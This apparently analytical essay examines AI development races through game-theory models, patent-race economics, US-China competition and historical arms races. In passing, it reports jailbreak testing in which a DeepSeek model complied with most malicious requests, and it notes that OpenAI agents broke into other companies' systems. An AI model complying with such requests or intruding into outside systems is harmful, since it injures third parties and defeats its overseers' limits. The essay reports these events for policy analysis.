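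Pacing is harder here when firms hide new AI models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger advantage before its rival notices. When the danger is intermediate, pacing fails if firms keep new models hidden for too long. This is an obstacle in practice, since American developers do hold models back for months. The two results on secrecy are compatible, because teams in the older race model cut safety when they see how close the race is, while firms in the newer one need to see whether a rival is keeping to an agreement. Inspectors who checked developers' speed without publishing their relative positions might avoid both problems.

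Even monitoring can backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that the other might never stop. Faster detection tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. This temptation loses its force only when detection is very fast or trust is high.

### What patent races add

Economists had long studied races for patents, in which the first company to make a discovery takes most of the reward. Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In the main model of their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Both results suggest that a company with a wide lead is under less pressure to hurry.

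Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, looked for a similar pattern in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition until margins fell to about 5 percent, then declined as margins fell further. They explained this with a model in which level rivals innovate to escape competition, while companies far behind give up because catching up would earn them too little. The pattern was strongest in industries where companies were technologically close.

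This matches Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the pressure is greatest between close rivals. But a patent race doesn't put everyone in danger, so extra effort often benefits the public.

Laboratory experiments with patent races give mixed results. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when following. Daniel Zizzo's earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave only limited support to Harris and Vickers' theory. Leaders didn't invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment in the way the theory predicts.

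All of this concerns effort, and a discouraged follower might spend less but take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on 338 people who played a simple AI race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved the player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more right away, but raised the risk of a personal setback at the end. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

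Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that higher risk would make players more careful and that risk-averse players would choose Safe more often. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that players reacted mainly to each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. When both had just played Safe, each step of lead cut those odds by about a quarter, though this result was barely statistically significant. The effect disappeared if the leader had just played Unsafe.

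So a lead may make the leader more careful and the follower more reckless. For AI, that would be worse overall if the follower's mistakes could harm everyone. The experiment is weak evidence about that case, however, because its players risked only their own winnings.

### The case for a wide lead

Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* applies the argument about close rivals to the United States and China. It says that if Chinese developers are level or only slightly behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also says that a US lead of 12 to 24 months would ease this pressure, give democracies time to write rules, and strengthen the US position in safety talks with China.

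The paper adds that it matters who leads, because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government's CAISI tested models using a common trick to get around their safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

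According to the lead-time formula, a 12-month lead at recent growth rates requires 28 to 50 times the follower's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires at least several hundred times. America's compute lead over China is far smaller, so Anthropic's target also depends on slowing Chinese software progress, for example by stopping distillation.

American behaviour hasn't followed the size of the lead as the argument predicts. On Epoch AI's measure, the lead over China peaked at 14 months in May 2024. That month, OpenAI dissolved the safety team to which it had promised a fifth of its compute. That year, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In July 2026, Kimi K3 seemed to have cut the lead to weeks, yet OpenAI paused some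 of its training that summer, and the heads of several American developers called for pacing in September.

These few events suggest that fear of China is a poor guide to how close China is. Trump replied to the pacing proposal that America was ahead and should stay ahead, which a politician can say whether the lead is one month or twenty months. The events don't prove that a narrow lead makes companies careful. OpenAI paused because its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and models in 2024 were much less dangerous.

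### How seeking a lead can start a race

The opposing argument is that a rival sees the pursuit of a lead as a threat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that people use to justify a race. They are that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other, even nuclear powers, and that governments know this and put survival first. If both are true, a government that saw itself losing would have good reason to steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centers or even attack them before it built superintelligence.

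On these assumptions, a lead long enough to be useful for safety would also be long enough to provoke an attack. The leader can avoid attack in only three ways. Its rival might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, which is difficult for a project of that size. Or the rival might think it could still win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no spare time for safety.

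Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (Read in the usual way, their table reverses these last two numbers, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a country should hold back too when:

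10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9

On these numbers, an 11 percent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make holding back the better choice. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, each country would race even against a rival certain to hold back. The disagreement is about how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman think it would be bad, because the winner would risk war, loss of control over its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Someone who thinks the winner could manage these risks will think it much harder to get both countries to hold back.

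Their argument is against a race to superintelligence, not against a general advantage in technology, which the United States could keep without threatening China's survival. A seven-month lead in commercial models looks more like a general advantage. But Americans sometimes sound as if they are racing to superintelligence. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

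Bauschard fears that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but in discussing China he assumes that AI will obey whichever state builds it.

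Racing also changes which risks officials will accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it if it doesn't. The government would go ahead if it considered both outcomes equally bad.

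Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, argues that the race is partly a story that could become self-fulfilling. He calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". In an article in Transformer, his co-author traces how American companies have used this idea. According to a report in the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can.) One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

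Talk of a race can also weaken the position of people in China who want caution. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before a large AI conference opened in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at the conference said that the plan's opening line, which says the United States is racing for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

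### How China has reacted

Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay fits the second argument better than the first. The commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported. The state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, who complained that Amodei wants China's eventual cooperation in slowing AI while using limits on chips and models to widen the American lead.

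The ministry's reaction is weak evidence about how China would respond to pacing alone, because Amodei had combined pacing with a request for tighter chip controls, which the ministry would probably have attacked in any essay. But the reaction casts doubt on Anthropic's hope that a longer American lead would bring China to safety talks.

China's spending on chips is a better test than its statements. As Anthropic points out, Beijing set up its main chip investment fund and its Made in China 2025 strategy years before the American controls of October 2022, so the controls didn't start the Chinese effort. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It was already growing before the controls, though the increase was larger after them. The 2019 round also came a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, so American pressure may have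 contributed to the earlier growth too.

Chinese spending on chipmaking machines rose faster, from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of this was probably stockpiling by companies that expected tighter rules. American pressure therefore seems to have accelerated an effort that China would have made anyway.

It is less clear that China is racing towards the same goal. Transformer notes that the government's AI Plus plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that in its latest five-year plan the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also not pooled the country's compute, as a serious state project would require. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies without giving one country lasting control.

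Some Chinese developers do want to build AGI, as the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have said, but they have far less money for it than their American rivals. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition, though, when a company can't buy the chips it wants. The absence of a state project is stronger evidence, because Beijing could pool the chips China already has. Beijing could still decide to start such a project, and a visible American rush to build superintelligence would be an obvious reason to do so.

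### Two earlier arms races

When Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898, Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world. At first, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, wanted just enough battleships that Britain could defeat them only by losing too many of its own to face other enemies. Britain's lead didn't discourage him, because he thought a smaller fleet would be enough.

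In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which was so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier battleships obsolete. Britain's lead had consisted mostly of those older ships, so Germany could now compete on much more equal terms. Three years later, British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. The fear was exaggerated, but Britain ordered eight new battleships that year instead of the four the government had planned.

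Britain eventually won the naval race by outbuilding Germany. From 1912 Germany moved money to its army, and in 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept 16 British battleships for every 10 German ones. A lead of 60 percent was enough to end the race because Germany believed that Britain would always pay to keep it. By then the rivalry had helped push Britain towards France and Russia, and Britain and Germany went to war in 1914.

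The American lead in nuclear missiles had a different effect. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his missiles from Cuba. The Americans then relaxed somewhat, and within a year the two countries had set up an emergency communications link and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based long-range missiles and had stopped adding more.

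Being far behind the United States didn't persuade Soviet leaders to give up the arms race. After the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that his country would never again let this happen to it. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based long-range missiles around 1970 and had about 1,500 by 1972, when the two sides first agreed to limit them. The crisis can't explain the whole build-up, because Soviet engineers were already developing some of the new missiles in 1962.

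In the battleship race the leader kept building and the follower stopped, while in the missile race the leader stopped and the follower caught up, after which they could agree on limits, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Parity in missiles was tolerable partly because extra missiles add little once each side can destroy the other. AI may have no such point, which would make it more dangerous for a leader to let its rival catch up. A new generation of AI models can also make an old lead worthless, as a new generation of battleships could.

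### Competition among American developers

A national lead does not separate American companies from each other. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 was five weeks old and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked next to it. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places. An American developer's closest rival is therefore usually another American developer, often only weeks behind.

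The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team feels the same enmity, but the calculation also works for each rival separately, and the leader can be only as safe as the most threatening rival allows. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.5 behind with an enmity of 1, which would allow the leader a safety level of up to 0.5. If an American rival is 0.05 behind with an enmity of only 0.2, the leader's safety can't exceed 0.25, even if its lead over the Chinese developer doubles.

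Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much harm this competition might do. He adds rivals to his earlier model of the period before AI outperforms top experts. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. A developer that reaches that point earlier has a better chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them.

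A developer therefore considers only part of the danger it creates but gets the whole benefit of being early. With three developers, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If all three had to move together, none could gain on the others, and they would accept the delay if it reduced the hazard by as little as 0.0025.

| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
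|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Common limit, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit, with no maximum delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent is again the AI Futures Project's figure, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three developers would spend half their compute on research. The table therefore shows how much a common limit could achieve if developers are racing as hard as he assumes, not whether they are. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, market competition accounts for less of the danger, though still a large part.

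Safety rules that don't limit speed reduce risk less in this model. If every developer had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, up from 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Developers would respond by taking compute from customers and raising the share they use for research from 50 to 75 percent. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to reduce some risks without slowing the race.

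Merging the developers would reduce the number of racers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent, assuming an enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 2, and full information. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with another careful developer that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead, but today OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly.

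A merger would also pool chips, which Gan's model leaves out. If three equal developers combined and research speed grew with the square root of compute, the merged company could do research 1.7 times as fast as each had alone, though it would have less reason to hurry. The merger would also concentrate power in a few hands, and Beijing would see it as much like the state project that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

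Agreed limits would avoid these problems. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. An agreement among American companies would in some ways be easier to enforce than one among rival countries, because one government can inspect all the companies and punish cheating. The companies would also need that government's help, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. Gan finds that one company holding back alone would improve safety much less than a common rule would, because its rivals would only partly slow down.

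Competition from China would limit even a perfect agreement among American developers. In Gan's model, the common rule that works best delays the most advanced AI by more than four years, and even its 12-month version is longer than a seven-month lead. Unless China also slowed down, American companies could safely use only part of the time the agreement gave them.
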